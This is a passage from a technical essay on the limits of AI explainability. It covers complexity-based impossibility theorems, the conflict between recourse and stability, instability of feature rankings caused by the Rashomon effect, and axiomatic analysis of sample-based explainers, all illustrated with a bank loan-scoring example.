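Theorists use *Kolmogorov complexity* to study how short an exact explanation of a particular model could be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a fixed translator can run programs from one language in another. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

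Kolmogorov complexity depends on what a model computes, not on the model's size. If the bank trained a neural network with a million learned numbers, and it happened to reproduce the scoring formula exactly, the network would have the same complexity as the formula, which fits in a line or two of code.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model, as a white-box surrogate does. In his complexity gap theorem, he proves that any explanation whose complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant must disagree with the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's program would also compute the model. The model's complexity could then be no greater than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is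 less complex.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. So does its counterpart, that a simple model has an equally simple perfect explanation, as with the bank's formula, which is its own explanation.

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong for at least one input. Rao also shows that the worst error is at least as large as the smallest possible difference between the model's output and some other output. For yes/no decisions, that means one wrong decision, which may concern an applicant who will never exist. For a score that can take any value, the smallest possible difference is zero, so the result sets no minimum size for the worst error.

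Rao has a stronger result for classifiers chosen at random. With 20 yes/no features, the full list of a classifier's decisions is about a million bits long. For nearly every such classifier, any explanation shorter than about 18% of the list gets at least a quarter of the applicants wrong. Rao states the result for almost any explanation shorter than the full list, which cannot be right, because an explanation that copies three quarters of the list and answers "refuse" for everyone else gets only about an eighth wrong. In any case, trained models are far from random, because training picks up regularities in the data.

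Many models change their output only gradually as the inputs change. For these, Rao builds an approximate explanation by dividing each input's range into steps and reporting one value for each cell of the resulting grid. With ten steps per input, three inputs give 1,000 cells and ten inputs give ten billion. The explanation is this long because the method has to work for every such model. Particular models can have much shorter explanations, such as a linear formula with ten inputs, which needs only eleven numbers.

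An explanation of a single case can be shorter still, because it only has to hold for similar applicants. Among northern applicants with ratios above 40%, the bank's formula reduces to two slopes and a constant.

### Can regulation have all three?

Rao concludes from the theorem that no regulatory framework can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. Without restrictions, models can exceed any limit on the complexity that people can understand. An understandable explanation must then contain some error, and he argues that this error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity between the model and its explanation grows.

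That last step does not follow, because the theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong for at least one input, however large the gap is. Suppose the bank used its usual formula for everyone with an income under £10 million, and an enormous arbitrary list of decisions for everyone above that. However complex the list made the model, a two-line explanation would still be right for practically every applicant. The three goals conflict if "negligible" means no error on any possible input, but not necessarily if a small average error is acceptable.

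The argument also assumes that more capable models must be more complex. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish the search, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the program counts as very simple. Reading it still would not help anyone understand why it made a particular move.

Rao's practical advice doesn't depend on the flawed step. He wants regulators to state both how complex an explanation may be and how much error they will tolerate, with stricter error limits for riskier uses. For the riskiest uses, they might also limit the model's complexity. A bank can't tell whether it has complied with a rule that requires "full explainability" without specifying how much error is allowed.

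### Adding the model's performance

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take into account how well the AI performs and how complex its task is. They consider systems that give a probability to each possible output, as a language model does. Their main result is an inequality:

average log perplexity + average explanation length ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input

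It holds up to a constant and some logarithmic terms, which are small when the other quantities are large.

| Term | What it measures | Condition it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Log perplexity | How improbable the AI considered the correct output: 0 bits if it was certain of it, 3 bits if it gave it one chance in eight | Good performance keeps this low |
| Explanation length | The number of bits in a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on that input | Interpretability requires this to be low |
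| Complexity of the output given the input | The length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input | A complex environment makes this high |

The fourth condition, complete faithfulness, is part of the definition of the explanation. A fixed program must be able to use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.

The proof constructs a program that prints the correct output. The program contains the explanation, which gives the probability of each output. A standard coding method assigns shorter code words to more probable outputs, so that the length of each code word is close to the output's log perplexity. The explanation and the correct output's code word are together enough to recover that output. The program must be at least as long as the shortest program that prints the correct output, whose length is the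 right-hand side of the inequality.

Suppose the shortest program for a correct answer averages 3,000 bits and the AI's log perplexity averages 2,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, completely faithful explanations must average at least about 980 bits, or 140 characters. A better AI with a log perplexity of 1,000 bits would need explanations about twice as long.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Most organisations can't simplify the environment and won't accept poor performance or uninterpretable explanations, so they should give up complete faithfulness.

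### How much the inequality rules out

There is no agreed formula for interpretability, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead. This is legitimate in an impossibility proof, because if every faithful explanation is too long to read, none is interpretable. A long but repetitive explanation is not a counterexample, because a short program could generate it, so it counts as short. But a short explanation isn't necessarily interpretable, as the chess program shows.

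They illustrate the human limit with reading speed. Someone who read 238 words a minute without stopping would take in about four billion bits a year, so she would need seven years to read a small language model with seven billion learned numbers stored at four bits each. Nobody can read the model's file, but it is only one completely faithful explanation of the model, and there may be a shorter one.

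A completely faithful explanation must give the correct probability of every output, even those the AI almost never produces, but it does not have to give any reasons. If the bank's model always makes the same decision about the same applicant, the single word "refused" is a completely faithful explanation of her case, because it implies that refusal has probability 1 and approval has probability 0.

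The result is much weaker for loans. A program can always contain the correct output and print it, so the complexity of an output can't exceed its length by more than a constant. A loan decision is one bit long, so the inequality sets practically no minimum length for its explanation.

Suzuki and Wang extend the result to explanations that cover every input at once, arguing that these must be at least as long as any explanation of a single case, up to a constant. For loan decisions, the minimum is still practically zero, because the inequality accounts only for complexity within a single output and not for complexity spread over many inputs. But by the earlier count of classifiers, an exact explanation of a whole yes/no model can need about as many bits as there are possible applicants.

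The inequality can set a higher minimum length for faithful explanations of long texts. A 500-word answer is about 20,000 bits of plain text, so the minimum could be thousands of bits. Apart from the constant, however, the minimum cannot exceed the length of the answer itself, which takes about two minutes to read. The inequality alone therefore cannot prove that every completely faithful explanation is unreadable unless the outputs are themselves too long to read.

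The minimum explanation length may be close to zero even for long outputs. Many questions have thousands of acceptable answers, and chance largely determines which one counts as correct, so even a perfect predictor would have a high log perplexity. That could account for the whole right-hand side and leave nothing for the explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nothing would follow about the length of explanations if they replaced complexity with entropy, the unavoidable uncertainty about the output.

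To illustrate the difference, they describe an environment in which the only correct output is one long string with no pattern. An AI that reliably produces the string has a log perplexity of zero, so its explanation must contain all the information in the string. The inequality therefore matters most when a system must reproduce fixed details that it cannot work out from the input, such as the entries in a telephone directory.

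The constant can matter too, because it depends on the program that interprets explanations. If that program already contains the telephone directory, an explanation can refer to the directory in a few words, but the constant is correspondingly larger. Human experts also bring much knowledge to an explanation, and the inequality doesn't estimate how much that knowledge shortens the explanation.

### Explaining only part of a model

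Researchers suspected that complete explanations are unreadable before these proofs appeared. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the claim that some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. It marks the claim as unproved because the argument for it treats an explanation as a mathematical proof and does not specify what accuracy is measured against. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off. The whole model and its training data might be a complete explanation, but nobody could understand it, while an understandable explanation would be only approximately correct.

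The usual reply is that few people need a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. Rao suggests specifying the relevant inputs, the tolerable error and the acceptable kinds of explanation for each purpose.

The refused applicant at the bank may want to know what would have got her the loan, and "a ratio of 36%" is an exact answer. A regulator may want to know how postcodes affect scores. The explanation "a northern postcode removes ten points if the ratio is above 40%, and otherwise has no effect" is exact for every applicant, although it leaves out income.

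Both answers are incomplete, but everything in them is true, so neither is an approximation. Mattioli and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that understandable explanations can be only approximately correct, and so do Suzuki and Wang when they advise regulators to assume that explanations will remain unfaithful. The theorems limit how much of a complex model a short explanation can cover, but the explanation can still be accurate about the part it covers.

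In a complex model, even the exact answer to a narrow question may be long, for instance if the effect of a postcode depended on two hundred other inputs. Partial explanations also let their writer choose what to omit. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the full record of the computation behind it, or something equivalent. Many simpler accounts fit the same decision, so a dishonest explainer can pick the most flattering one. A bank that wanted to hide its postcode penalty could send every northern applicant a true counterfactual about her ratio. Partial explanations are therefore safer when the applicant or regulator chooses the question.

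### Must an accurate model be opaque?

The much older claim that accurate models have to be opaque is about how well a model predicts the world, whereas faithfulness is about how well an explanation reflects the model. Mattioli and colleagues treat the two issues separately. They accept that an interpretable model may be highly accurate, but expect that a complete explanation of it would usually still be too much for a person to understand.

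*Improving Explanations* (2026), a paper on choosing which features a model should use, summarises the disagreement. One side holds that more complex models are more accurate but less interpretable. The other accepts this in theory but argues that the trade-off seldom appears in practice, largely because there is no objective measure of interpretability.

In theory, the best model of any size must be at least as accurate as the best small model, because the small models are among the candidates. But it may be no more accurate, and with limited data a complex model may learn chance patterns in the sample that make its predictions on new data less accurate.

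In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. She argued that simple models often do just as well when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features, as a bank's data usually do. She also pointed out that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would be equivalent to the black box, which would make the original unnecessary. Rao's theorem formalizes a similar point. Rudin's solution is to choose a model simple enough to be its own explanation, which loses nothing if that model is as accurate as the alternatives.

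Recent experiments on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature, largely support her. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents KernelICL, which replaces the last step of a large pretrained model with a weighted average of known outcomes. At the bank, it would use past borrowers' outcomes to predict whether an applicant will repay, and a loan officer could look up how much each borrower counted. Across 55 datasets its accuracy was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the opaque model TabICL. However, only the last step can be inspected, so the officer could not see why the model's neural network gave some borrowers more weight than others.

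*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network that breaks its internal signals into separate features that people can interpret. On two datasets, it matched all the black-box models in the main comparison, including XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. On another dataset, it did worse than two of the leading neural models, one of which is partly interpretable. The figures for those leading models came from their own papers, which used different training procedures, so small differences mean little.

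The choice of simple model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. The best methods for predicting a number were explainable boosting machines, which learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. No method was consistently best at choosing between two classes, such as "repays" and "defaults". The characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best, so a bank would have to try several.

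Billa and colleagues compared these methods only with one another, so their results do not show that simple models match black boxes. For that claim, they cite a narrower study by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly of models that add up one curve per input, and call it strong evidence against the trade-off. Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for especially sparse models took much longer to train. This drawback is probably small for a bank that trains a model once and uses it for thousands of decisions.

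None of this evidence covers systems that generate text or images. Suzuki and Wang note that computers could not generate text well enough until large language models arrived, and suggest that no short program will ever do so. They present this as a hypothesis because nobody can calculate how complex the task is.

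## Faithful explanations and stable ones

Faithfulness conflicts with shortness only when a model is complex, but it can conflict with stability even when the model can be written in one line. Input stability means that similar applicants get similar explanations, and retraining stability means that explanations stay similar when the model is retrained. The two raise separate problems, each with its own impossibility theorem.

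### A model that jumps

For a northern applicant with a typical income, the bank's joint penalty lowers the score from 61 to 49 when the ratio rises from 39% to 41%. SHAP's attribution to the ratio changes from −9 to −16, and its attribution to the postcode changes from 0 to −5, so a rise of two percentage points in the ratio makes the postcode a reason for the score.

Any additively complete attribution must jump here, because the attributions have to add up to a total that jumps by ten points at the threshold. An explainer that removed the jump would give at least one person attributions that add up to the wrong score. If the bank dislikes the jump, it should change the model rather than the explainer.

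### Advice that has to reverse

The conflict also arises for models whose output changes gradually, if people use the explanation to find *recourse*, a change they could make to get a better decision. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites the argument that explanations for similar inputs should not differ radically, because such differences are hard to justify. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that explanations cannot always meet this requirement and also provide recourse.

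They read an attribution as a direction, so that a positive number means "raise this feature" and a negative number means "lower it". Each person can move only a limited distance. An attribution method is *recourse sensitive* if it points everyone who can reach a good outcome towards one. This requirement is very weak, because any direction that works will do and people with no way to succeed may receive any explanation. Input stability here means that the attribution is continuous, so it must not jump as the input varies.

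Suppose that applicants have a single feature x, the bank accepts them when |x| is at least 1, and they can change x by at most 1. For example, the bank might make unsecured loans of up to £5,000 and secured loans of £15,000 or more, but none in between. Then x is the amount requested minus £10,000, divided by £5,000.

An applicant between −1 and 0 can succeed only by moving left, so the attribution must be negative. Between 0 and 1 it must be positive. A continuous function that is negative just below 0 and positive just above it must be zero at 0. But an applicant at 0 can succeed by moving either way, and an attribution of zero gives no direction. So no attribution method can be both continuous and recourse sensitive for this model. In terms of the amount requested, a person who requests £9,900 should ask for less and a person who requests £10,100 should ask for more, although their requests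 differ by only £200.

How much applicants can change their requests also matters. If they could change them by only £4,000, nobody strictly between £9,000 and £11,000 could succeed, and a continuous attribution could pass through zero there without failing anyone. If they could change them by £6,000, everyone in that range could succeed by asking for either less or more. A continuous attribution would still have to be negative below £9,000 and positive above £11,000, so it would be zero for someone who could succeed by changing their request in either direction.

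The general theorem covers any maximum distance and almost any goal that depends only on the model's output. For each combination, Fokkema and colleagues construct a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The model's function is flat in the middle and changes on both sides, and they place it along a line when there are many features. The theorem does not imply that every model causes the conflict. They give an exact test for whether a method can have both properties when people can change only one feature. Such a method exists if everyone who needs to move can be assigned a direction that works, with a gap between the regions assigned to different directions. If people whom the model already accepts have an attribution of zero, they need a similar gap.

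Each existing method must either be discontinuous or sometimes fail to provide recourse. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over many noisy copies of the input, is always continuous, so it sometimes fails to provide recourse. When the model computes x² and the user wants a higher output, SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0 even though a move in either direction would raise the output. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse when any is within reach, so it must sometimes change abruptly. If a model with two features accepts everyone outside a circle, two applicants on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are.

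Fokkema and colleagues also tried several methods on a model that accepts profile pictures with enough contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all produced flat maps. Following any of them would have left the contrast unchanged, even though darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

### Ways around the recourse theorem

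Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability rather than recourse when an explanation is meant to help someone change a decision. They also look for cases in which an explanation can be stable and still offer recourse.

One is a model whose accepted region is *convex*, meaning that everyone on a straight line between two accepted applicants is also accepted. The nearest accepted point is then unique and moves gradually as the applicant's details change. Any linear score has this property, but Fokkema and colleagues consider the condition very restrictive.

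Convexity is sufficient but not necessary, as the bank's scoring model shows. Among northern applicants, someone with £50,000 and a ratio of 40% gets the loan, as does someone with £70,000 and 45%, but someone halfway between them scores 57.5 and is refused. The accepted region is therefore not convex. But if £1,000 of income and one percentage point of ratio are equally hard to change, and applicants change only one of them, lowering the ratio is always the shortest route to a loan. So "lower your ratio" is stable advice for every refused applicant, and the size of the necessary cut changes gradually. SHAP values for the same model, however, jump at a ratio of 40%. Whether a faithful explanation can be stable therefore depends on the question it answers as well as on the model.

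Another option is to explain the decision with more abstract features. The bank could tell everyone who requests an unavailable amount to request one further from £10,000. This advice is the same on both sides of the midpoint and also works at the midpoint.

An explainer can also return a set of options. One that returns only a single counterfactual is bound to be unstable midway between two decision boundaries, so *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) presents an algorithm that builds up a set of counterfactuals and filters out candidates that are too similar. A letter offering "£5,000 or £15,000" to every refused applicant would be perfectly stable, but partly because it included options that some applicants couldn't use, such as £15,000 for someone who can afford only £6,000. If the bank removed the options each applicant couldn't use, the letters to applicants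 at £9,900 and £10,100 would again have nothing in common. Fokkema and colleagues suggest sets only as a preliminary idea, along with weaker definitions of continuity that suit sets.

If the bank tolerated a few jumps in its advice, they would affect more people than those who request exactly £10,000, the only amount with two equally near alternatives. Anyone requesting close to £10,000 would get the opposite advice to someone asking for slightly more or slightly less, and people often ask for round numbers. Fokkema and colleagues expect such conflicts in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks, but they do not measure how many people are affected.

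Experiments show a milder trade-off between stability and other properties. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley values behind SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. Versions whose explanations concentrated on fewer features, and changed more when the decision changed, were also more sensitive to small changes in the input. The sensitivity measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, so it partly accounts for sharp changes in the output.

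Whether the stable or the more selective versions were more faithful depended on the test. The stable versions did better when the researchers removed features in order of importance and measured the drop in the model's confidence, while the more selective versions did better when the researchers put the features back.

### Equally good models, opposite explanations

Retraining raises a different problem because it changes the model itself. Several different models can fit the same data equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

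Suppose that among the bank's past southern applicants, every £1,000 less in income came with a ratio one percentage point higher. The bank's formula takes off half a point for each £1,000 less in income and one point for each percentage point more in the ratio. A second formula swaps these two deductions. Each of these applicants gets the same score from both formulas. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a ratio of 40% gets 55 from either, but the first formula attributes −5 to income and −10 to the ratio, while the second attributes −10 to income and −5 to the ratio.

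Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, build a theorem on such cases. They rank features by their importance across a whole dataset, for instance by the average size of their SHAP values. A group of correlated features has the *Rashomon property* if, for any two features in it, one model gives more importance to the first and another model gives more to the second. When this holds, no ranking can be faithful to every model, stable across models and total, meaning that it orders every pair without ties. The proof takes four steps:

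1. Take two features, such as income and the ratio, and two models that rank them in opposite orders.
2. A total ranking must put one above the other. Suppose it puts the ratio first.
3. A stable ranking must do the same for both models.
4. One of the models gives more importance to income, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Putting income first would make it unfaithful to the other.

Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. It needs no assumption beyond the Rashomon property.

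These definitions conflict whenever two models rank two features in opposite orders, because a faithful ranking must follow the model and a stable ranking must stay the same for every model. Caraker and colleagues summarise the result as "pick two" of the three properties, but their formal definition of faithfulness is too strict for that, since it requires the ranking to put one feature above another whenever the model does. A tie between income and the ratio would then be unfaithful to both of the bank's formulas, and faithfulness would conflict with stability even without totality. The three-way choice requires a weaker definition, under which a faithful ranking may contain ties but must never reverse the model's order. The proof still works with this definition, and the paper's later measure of unfaithfulness uses it.

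### How often the order changes

The theorem's practical importance depends on how often the Rashomon property holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that the property is inevitable when two features are interchangeable in the data and training involves chance. Neither feature has an advantage, so each should be the more important one in half of the training runs.

They sometimes state this for any correlated features, which is too broad because the argument relies on the symmetry. Their own data include a counterexample. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order of the two was stable. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.7, two features with equal effects swapped ranks about half the time, but features whose effects differed by about 20% never did. At a correlation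 of 0.9, with the same difference in effects, the order reversed 48% of the time in one of their experiments and never in another. Elsewhere in the paper they say clearly that instability requires similar importance as well as correlation.

For their main survey, Caraker and colleagues used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they recorded the share of models that put the pair in the less common order. This *flip rate* can be at most 50%. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%.

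The survey did not measure how often the top-ranked feature changes, although the paper's introduction describes this result as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of datasets. A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, which could be the thirtieth and thirty-first on the list. Instability appeared in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 93% of the others. Part of that difference is probably due to the number of pairs, since 20 features already form 190 pairs.

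Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because, with 20 models, a pair with a true flip rate of 10% is detected only about a third of the time. But using so few models also produces false alarms, since a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the 10% threshold. If the pairs were independent, a dataset with ten such pairs would be counted as unstable more than half the time. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

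Whether a feature ranking is stable also depends on what counts as retraining. On a dataset of breast tumours, changing the random seed had no effect on the ranking unless the training method sampled rows or columns at random. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained on different subsets of the rows, 45 of the 435 feature pairs became unstable.

Other researchers have found similar disagreement with different models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method for listing the best small decision trees for a dataset, and compares the ranking from the best tree with one based on 10,000 near-best trees. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), agreement between the two rankings was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a bank dataset. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) examines models that interpret driving scenes. On a scale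 from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), similarly accurate models of one type averaged 0.32 and those of another type averaged 0.07.

Caraker and colleagues also predict how much two correlated features will differ in importance. In a boosted model, the feature that the first tree uses absorbs the signal the two features share. With a correlation of ρ, a fraction 1 − ρ² remains for the other feature, so the model should use the first feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other. The table compares this prediction with the ratios they measured for trees of different depths.

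| Correlation ρ | Predicted ratio | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

At high correlations, the measured ratios are far below the prediction. For deep trees, the ratios hardly depend on the correlation, and at ρ = 0.3 they exceed the prediction. A correction for how little of the signal one split can capture gives a reasonable fit for trees of depth 1, but not for the deepest trees. The ranking theorem does not depend on this formula, and a ranking can reverse as easily when the lead is small as when it is large.

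### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, is to train about 25 models and average each feature's importance across them. The bank can still make its decisions with a single model and use the others only for the explanation. Interchangeable features should have nearly equal averages, which the bank can report as a tie: "Your income and your debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main reasons." In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%.

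The bank also needs a rule for declaring ties, because averaging alone does not create them. The proof that the averages are exactly equal assumes that each feature dominates in the same number of models, which is impossible with two features and 25 models. One feature will come out slightly ahead, and if the two are interchangeable, another 25 models would reverse the order half the time. Caraker and colleagues provide a suitable test, which treats two features as indistinguishable if their average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors.

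Features that are almost interchangeable take many more models to separate. In the breast tumour data, two measurements of tumour size had a flip rate of 44.8% with single models and 29.8% with averages of 25. With averages of 50, the flip rate was zero, and one measurement ranked slightly above the other. That zero is probably an artefact, because Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 different models would be identical. Their formula predicts a flip rate of about 14% for averages of 50, and that reducing it to 5% would take about 120 models.

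An average also hides how much the models disagree. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes alternatives, such as reporting the range of each feature's importance across all near-best models, or reporting only the orderings that hold consistently. For the applicant with £30,000 and a ratio of 40%, the bank could say that the ratio accounts for between a third and two thirds of the gap, depending on the formula, which is more informative than reporting a tie.

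All these summaries describe what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from the model in use. If the bank uses its original formula, the ratio matters twice as much as income for this applicant, and a summary that ranks the two as tied hides this. She would get the loan with a ratio of 35% under that formula, but would need 30% under the second.

Someone auditing one deployed model may therefore not need explanations that stay stable under retraining. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model's ranking is reproducible, and that the problem arises when the model is retrained or compared with others. Stability does matter to a researcher who wants to know what predicts default in general, and to a bank that retrains every month and has to give returning applicants consistent reasons. In a simulation of a lender using five correlated kinds of income, the main reason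 for refusal changed for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Caraker and colleagues draw the same conclusion about discrimination audits that rely on a single training run.

An auditor may also want to know why the bank chose this model. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) studies *x-hacking*, which means choosing among equally accurate models to get a convenient explanation. A bank could choose a model that makes postcodes look unimportant, and every explanation the bank then gave could still be faithful to that model.

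Woźnica and colleagues tested two packages that build and compare models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each set of near-best models, they found the feature that ranked near the top in the largest share of models, and used the share of models in which it did not as a measure of exposure to x-hacking. H2O's explanations were much less stable than AutoGluon's. Some of this difference may come from the measurements, because they used one method to calculate importance for all of AutoGluon's models but a different method for H2O's deep-learning models than for its others. They also go too far in saying that a score of zero rules out manipulation, because income could rank near the top in every model while the importance of postcodes still varied between models.

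### Finding the source of the instability

The bank can find out whether the explainer or the model is responsible by changing one thing at a time. If it explains the same applicant twice with the same model and gets different answers, the explainer caused the difference. Caraker and colleagues ran this check on a neural network for the breast tumour data. When they repeated SHAP on one fixed network, with a new random sample of 50 background cases each time, 11% of feature pairs were unstable. With 200 background cases, 4% were. When they trained 20 different networks, 87% were unstable, so most of that instability came from the models.

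The choice of test cases can also affect stability. With boosted trees, 162 pairs were unstable when each model had its own test set, but only 102 were when all the models shared one.

For two similar applicants, the bank should compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. An explanation that changes abruptly at the 40% threshold, or where the shortest route to a loan switches direction, accurately reflects the model. If the model has no such change nearby, the explainer is probably causing the difference. For example, some counterfactual explainers search step by step from the applicant's position and can settle on very different answers from almost identical starting points.

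Whether a small change should lead to a new explanation can also depend on the subject being studied. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) aims for stable counterfactuals and treats small changes, such as random noise, as unimportant. But it acknowledges that a study of climate change and sea turtles might need explanations that respond to slight changes in temperature.

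If retraining produces a model that gives the same output as the old one for every possible input, an explainer that uses only outputs has no reason to treat the two differently. The bank's two formulas give the same output for every past southern applicant, but different outputs if someone pays off a debt without earning more. Their conflicting explanations are a useful warning that the bank's records cannot show which formula is right.

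An explainer can score worse on stability for giving such a warning. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose an index that falls as explanations change more. They score several kinds of change separately, including noise in the inputs, duplicated features and updates to the model. Their requirement for updates concerns small changes to a model's learned numbers, when it is reasonable to expect stable explanations. But they also apply the index to models retrained with a new seed, which may work quite differently from the original.

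The bank's form letter would get a perfect score on this index. Sengupta and colleagues say the index should complement measures of faithfulness, not replace them. Their results support this, because mutual information was among the methods that scored consistently high, even though it is a statistic about the whole dataset and does not explain individual cases.

Measures that compare explanations with a fixed correct answer have a similar flaw. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) shows that such a measure can give the same explanation a high score for two models with similar predictions, even when the relative importance of their features differs. An explainer tuned to score well on it could give the bank identical explanations for its two formulas, although only one would approve the applicant at a ratio of 35%.

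## Which sets of formal properties are compatible

The theorems on recourse and on feature rankings each rule out one combination of properties. In the *axiomatic method*, a researcher starts with a list of properties and works out all the combinations that are possible. She states each property as an *axiom*, a condition that all of an explainer's answers must meet, and proves which axioms follow from others. She then looks for the minimal incompatible sets, where dropping any one axiom removes the conflict, and the maximal compatible sets, where adding any other axiom creates one. Finally, she identifies which explainers satisfy each compatible set.

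To prove that a set of axioms is incompatible, a researcher needs only one case where no possible explanation satisfies them all. Proving that they are compatible requires an explainer that satisfies them all in every case. Such an explainer may be useless, as some of the explainers used in these proofs are.

### Reasons drawn from a sample

*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) applies the method to sufficient reasons, which *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) and many other papers call abductive explanations. A true sufficient reason holds for every possible applicant, which can be impractical to check. If the bank recorded 30 yes/no facts about each applicant, there would be more than a billion possible applicants, and a reason with two conditions would fit a quarter of them. Some explainers therefore check reasons only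 against a sample, such as the bank's past applicants. Testing a reason against 10,000 past applicants takes at most about 300,000 comparisons.

Amgoud and colleagues consider ten axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | A reason contains only values that the applicant actually has |
| Validity | Nobody in the sample fits the reason but got a different decision |
| Success | Every applicant gets at least one reason |
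| Coherence | No possible applicant could fit reasons for two different decisions |
| Irreducibility | Every condition is needed: without it, the reason would also fit someone in the sample who got a different decision |
| Strong Irreducibility | The same, except that this someone can be any possible applicant |
| Completeness | The explainer lists every reason that holds in the sample |
| Strong Completeness | The explainer lists every reason that holds for all possible applicants |
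| Monotonicity | Enlarging the sample never removes a reason |
| Counter-Monotonicity | Enlarging the sample never adds a reason |

"Completeness" has yet another meaning here, unrelated to additive completeness. Despite their name, the strong versions require less. Irreducibility implies Strong Irreducibility because anyone in the sample who shows that a condition is needed is also a possible applicant. Completeness implies Strong Completeness because a reason that holds for all possible applicants also holds in the sample.

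Strong Completeness in turn implies Success, because an applicant's full list of values guarantees her decision. Feasibility, Validity and Completeness together imply Counter-Monotonicity. Any reason that holds in a larger sample also holds in a smaller one, so a complete explainer lists it for both.

Success, Feasibility and Coherence together guarantee Validity. Suppose a reason given for refusing one applicant a loan also fitted someone in the sample who got one. Success and Feasibility require the explainer to give a reason for the second person's acceptance that fits him. He would then fit a reason for refusal and a reason for acceptance, which Coherence forbids.

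### Five combinations that fail

Amgoud and colleagues use an example with two features that have two values each. We can apply it to bank applicants who all earn £60,000, live in the north or the south, and have a ratio of 30% or 45%. The sample starts with two northern applicants. The bank refuses the one with a ratio of 45%, who scores 55, and accepts the one with a ratio of 30%, who scores 80. In this sample, "a ratio of 45%" is a valid reason for the refusal. It stops being valid when the sample gains a southern applicant with a ratio of 45%, who scores 65 and gets the loan. A valid reason must now include both the ratio and the northern postcode.

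An explainer that satisfies Feasibility, Validity, Success and Irreducibility must return the ratio alone for the first sample, because the postcode would be superfluous, and the pair for the second. Enlarging the sample therefore removes one reason and adds another, so the four axioms are incompatible with Monotonicity and also with Counter-Monotonicity.

A more serious conflict involves Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility. An explainer that works from a sample cannot always answer, never contradict itself and never include a superfluous condition. The counterexample has three cases and three outcomes. In loan terms, suppose that a bank can accept an application, refuse it or refer it to a manager:

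| Income | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Refuse |
| High | Low | Accept |
| Low | Low | Refer |

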